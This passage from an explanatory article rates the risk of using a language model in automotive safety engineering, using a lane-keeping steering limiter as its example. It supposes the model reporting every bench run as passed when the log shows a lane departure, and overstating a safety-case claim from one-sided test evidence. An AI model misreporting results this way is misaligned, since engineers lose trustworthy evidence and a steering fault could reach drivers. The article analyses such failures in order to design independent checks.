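A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control unit to a simulated car. Becker and colleagues suggest one in which the control unit sends a wrong torque command to the steering while the simulated car is following its lane. The system has to detect the fault and keep the car in its lane. Another test swaps the signals for the left and right lane markings.

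Suppose the faulty limiter lets through a leftward steering command on the test bench. The log shows the car leaving its lane, but the model's report lists all runs as passed. Safety validation can still reveal the fault, but only if someone repeats the same command in a real car, which a team is less likely to do after a clean report.

Bench results may also matter more in future. According to an interview with the supplier Aptiv in S&P Global's *The V-Model, recompiled*, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already accepts simulation and hardware-in-the-loop evidence. Functions that need the highest assurance still require comparison with physical tests before approval. Where bench tests replace test drives, fewer checks follow the report, so a wrong verdict in it becomes more critical.

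The last use is writing the safety case. The model might state that tests have shown the limiter works and cite a real test report that covers only torque to the right, so the evidence supports only half of the claim.

*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls the hallucination risk of language models used alone unacceptable for certification. It proposes a database that links each requirement to its implementation, tests, evidence and clause in the standard. The database would expose a reference to a test that doesn't exist, but it would help less with the limiter, where the test exists and the link to it is valid. Someone still has to decide that the claim needs tests in both directions, preferably before reading a draft that treats one direction as enough.

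### Changing one factor at a time

| Change | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| The C function is QM instead of ASIL D | Medium | Low |
| A script rechecks the raw data behind the test report | High | Low |
| The model changes the time limit a week before release | Medium | High |

In the QM case, the model writes a function that counts how often the driver switches lane centering on. The same kind of coding error is just as likely and as easy to find, but it only produces a wrong number in a service menu. If the function runs in its own protected memory and the model can't edit anything else, the tool impact also falls from TI2 to TI1. Without that separation, the rating stays medium, because the counter could disturb the limiter.

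Rechecking the test report with a script lowers the rating by two levels, the largest change of the three. The script reads the simulated car's position in every run and marks the run as failed if the car left its lane. It also has to compare the runs with the test plan to detect missing ones. TD1 is then plausible for these verdicts, but not for anything the script can't check, such as whether a vibration in the steering wheel would alarm a driver. The model must not be able to edit the logs, the script or the plan.

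By contrast, the late requirement change can get a higher rating than the same change made early in the project. Suppose drivers complain that the system switches off too often on rutted roads, and the team asks the model to relax the 100-millisecond limit slightly. Early in the project, both the requirements review and safety validation could reveal a mistake. A week before release, validation is over, so the rating stays at medium only if the team repeats the relevant drives. Otherwise, only the review remains and the rating rises to high. With the engineers' list of numbers and the comparison script, the rating would be low even in the last week, provided the engineers update the list themselves. The script takes seconds to run, so the team has no reason to skip it under time pressure.

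The ratings change less than they should when the project uses AI for all six jobs at once. If people do the rest of the work, four checks can reveal the fault in the limiter. If the model also writes the unit tests and judges the bench results, it may miss the left-hand fault in both, leaving only the code review and safety validation to catch it. If each check catches 60% of faults, as in the earlier examples, the chance that the fault escapes rises from 2.6% to 16%. The rating is still medium, because the rule gives the same rating for two checks as for four. A company should therefore also rate its uses of AI together, and count a check only if it doesn't rely on the same model.

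### How a consultancy's matrix compares

In *AI in Safety-Critical Engineering*, the consultancy LHP Engineering Solutions publishes its own matrix of recommendations for how to treat AI, according to the side of the V and the ASIL. The mildest recommendation is to record where each AI-made document came from, and the strictest is to keep AI out until the company has qualified it at TCL3. The advice is industry opinion based on LHP's work with clients. LHP gives no error rates and sells help with the problems it describes.

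LHP favours AI for work early in the V-model that people can review, such as first drafts of requirements from regulations, searches for missing links between documents, and lists of test cases for QM and ASIL A. It is much more cautious on the right side of the V. From ASIL B upwards, it doesn't accept AI-generated unit tests as evidence unless they trace to a specified requirement and the company has qualified the workflow. It also warns that safety arguments drafted by a model tend to resemble generic safety arguments rather than the project's own reasoning.

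Most of this agrees with the steering ratings. The test report and the safety case have high ratings in the example, and LHP wants tight control over both kinds of work. Both approaches are also more lenient with QM work and call for caution with tests that a model writes for its own code.

A matrix with only project phase and ASIL as axes differs most from the steering example's ratings on the hazard analysis (HARA). The matrix gives the HARA, the technical requirements and the code the same recommendation, because all three are on the left side of the V and affect ASIL D here. In the steering example, the HARA is rated high and the other two medium, because far fewer checks can reveal a wrong hazard rating than a wrong line of code.

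LHP's reasoning supports a stricter view of using AI for the HARA. It considers AI useful when people can check the result against an existing source of truth, and risky when the AI's output becomes that source. Engineers can check a requirement against a regulation, but the HARA is itself the source for a new steering system's ASILs. LHP doesn't list hazard analysis among its favoured uses, so a company that follows LHP's text may be more careful with the HARA than one that considers only which side of the V an activity is on.

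LHP is mainly concerned with whether an assessor will accept the work, so it puts great weight on records of the prompt, model version, input, output and reviewer. The steering ratings concern whether an error can reach the road. Such a record wouldn't lower any of the six ratings, because it doesn't show that the limiter ignores torque to the left. Once someone has found that fault, the team can use the record to look up what else the same model wrote and check those functions for the same mistake.
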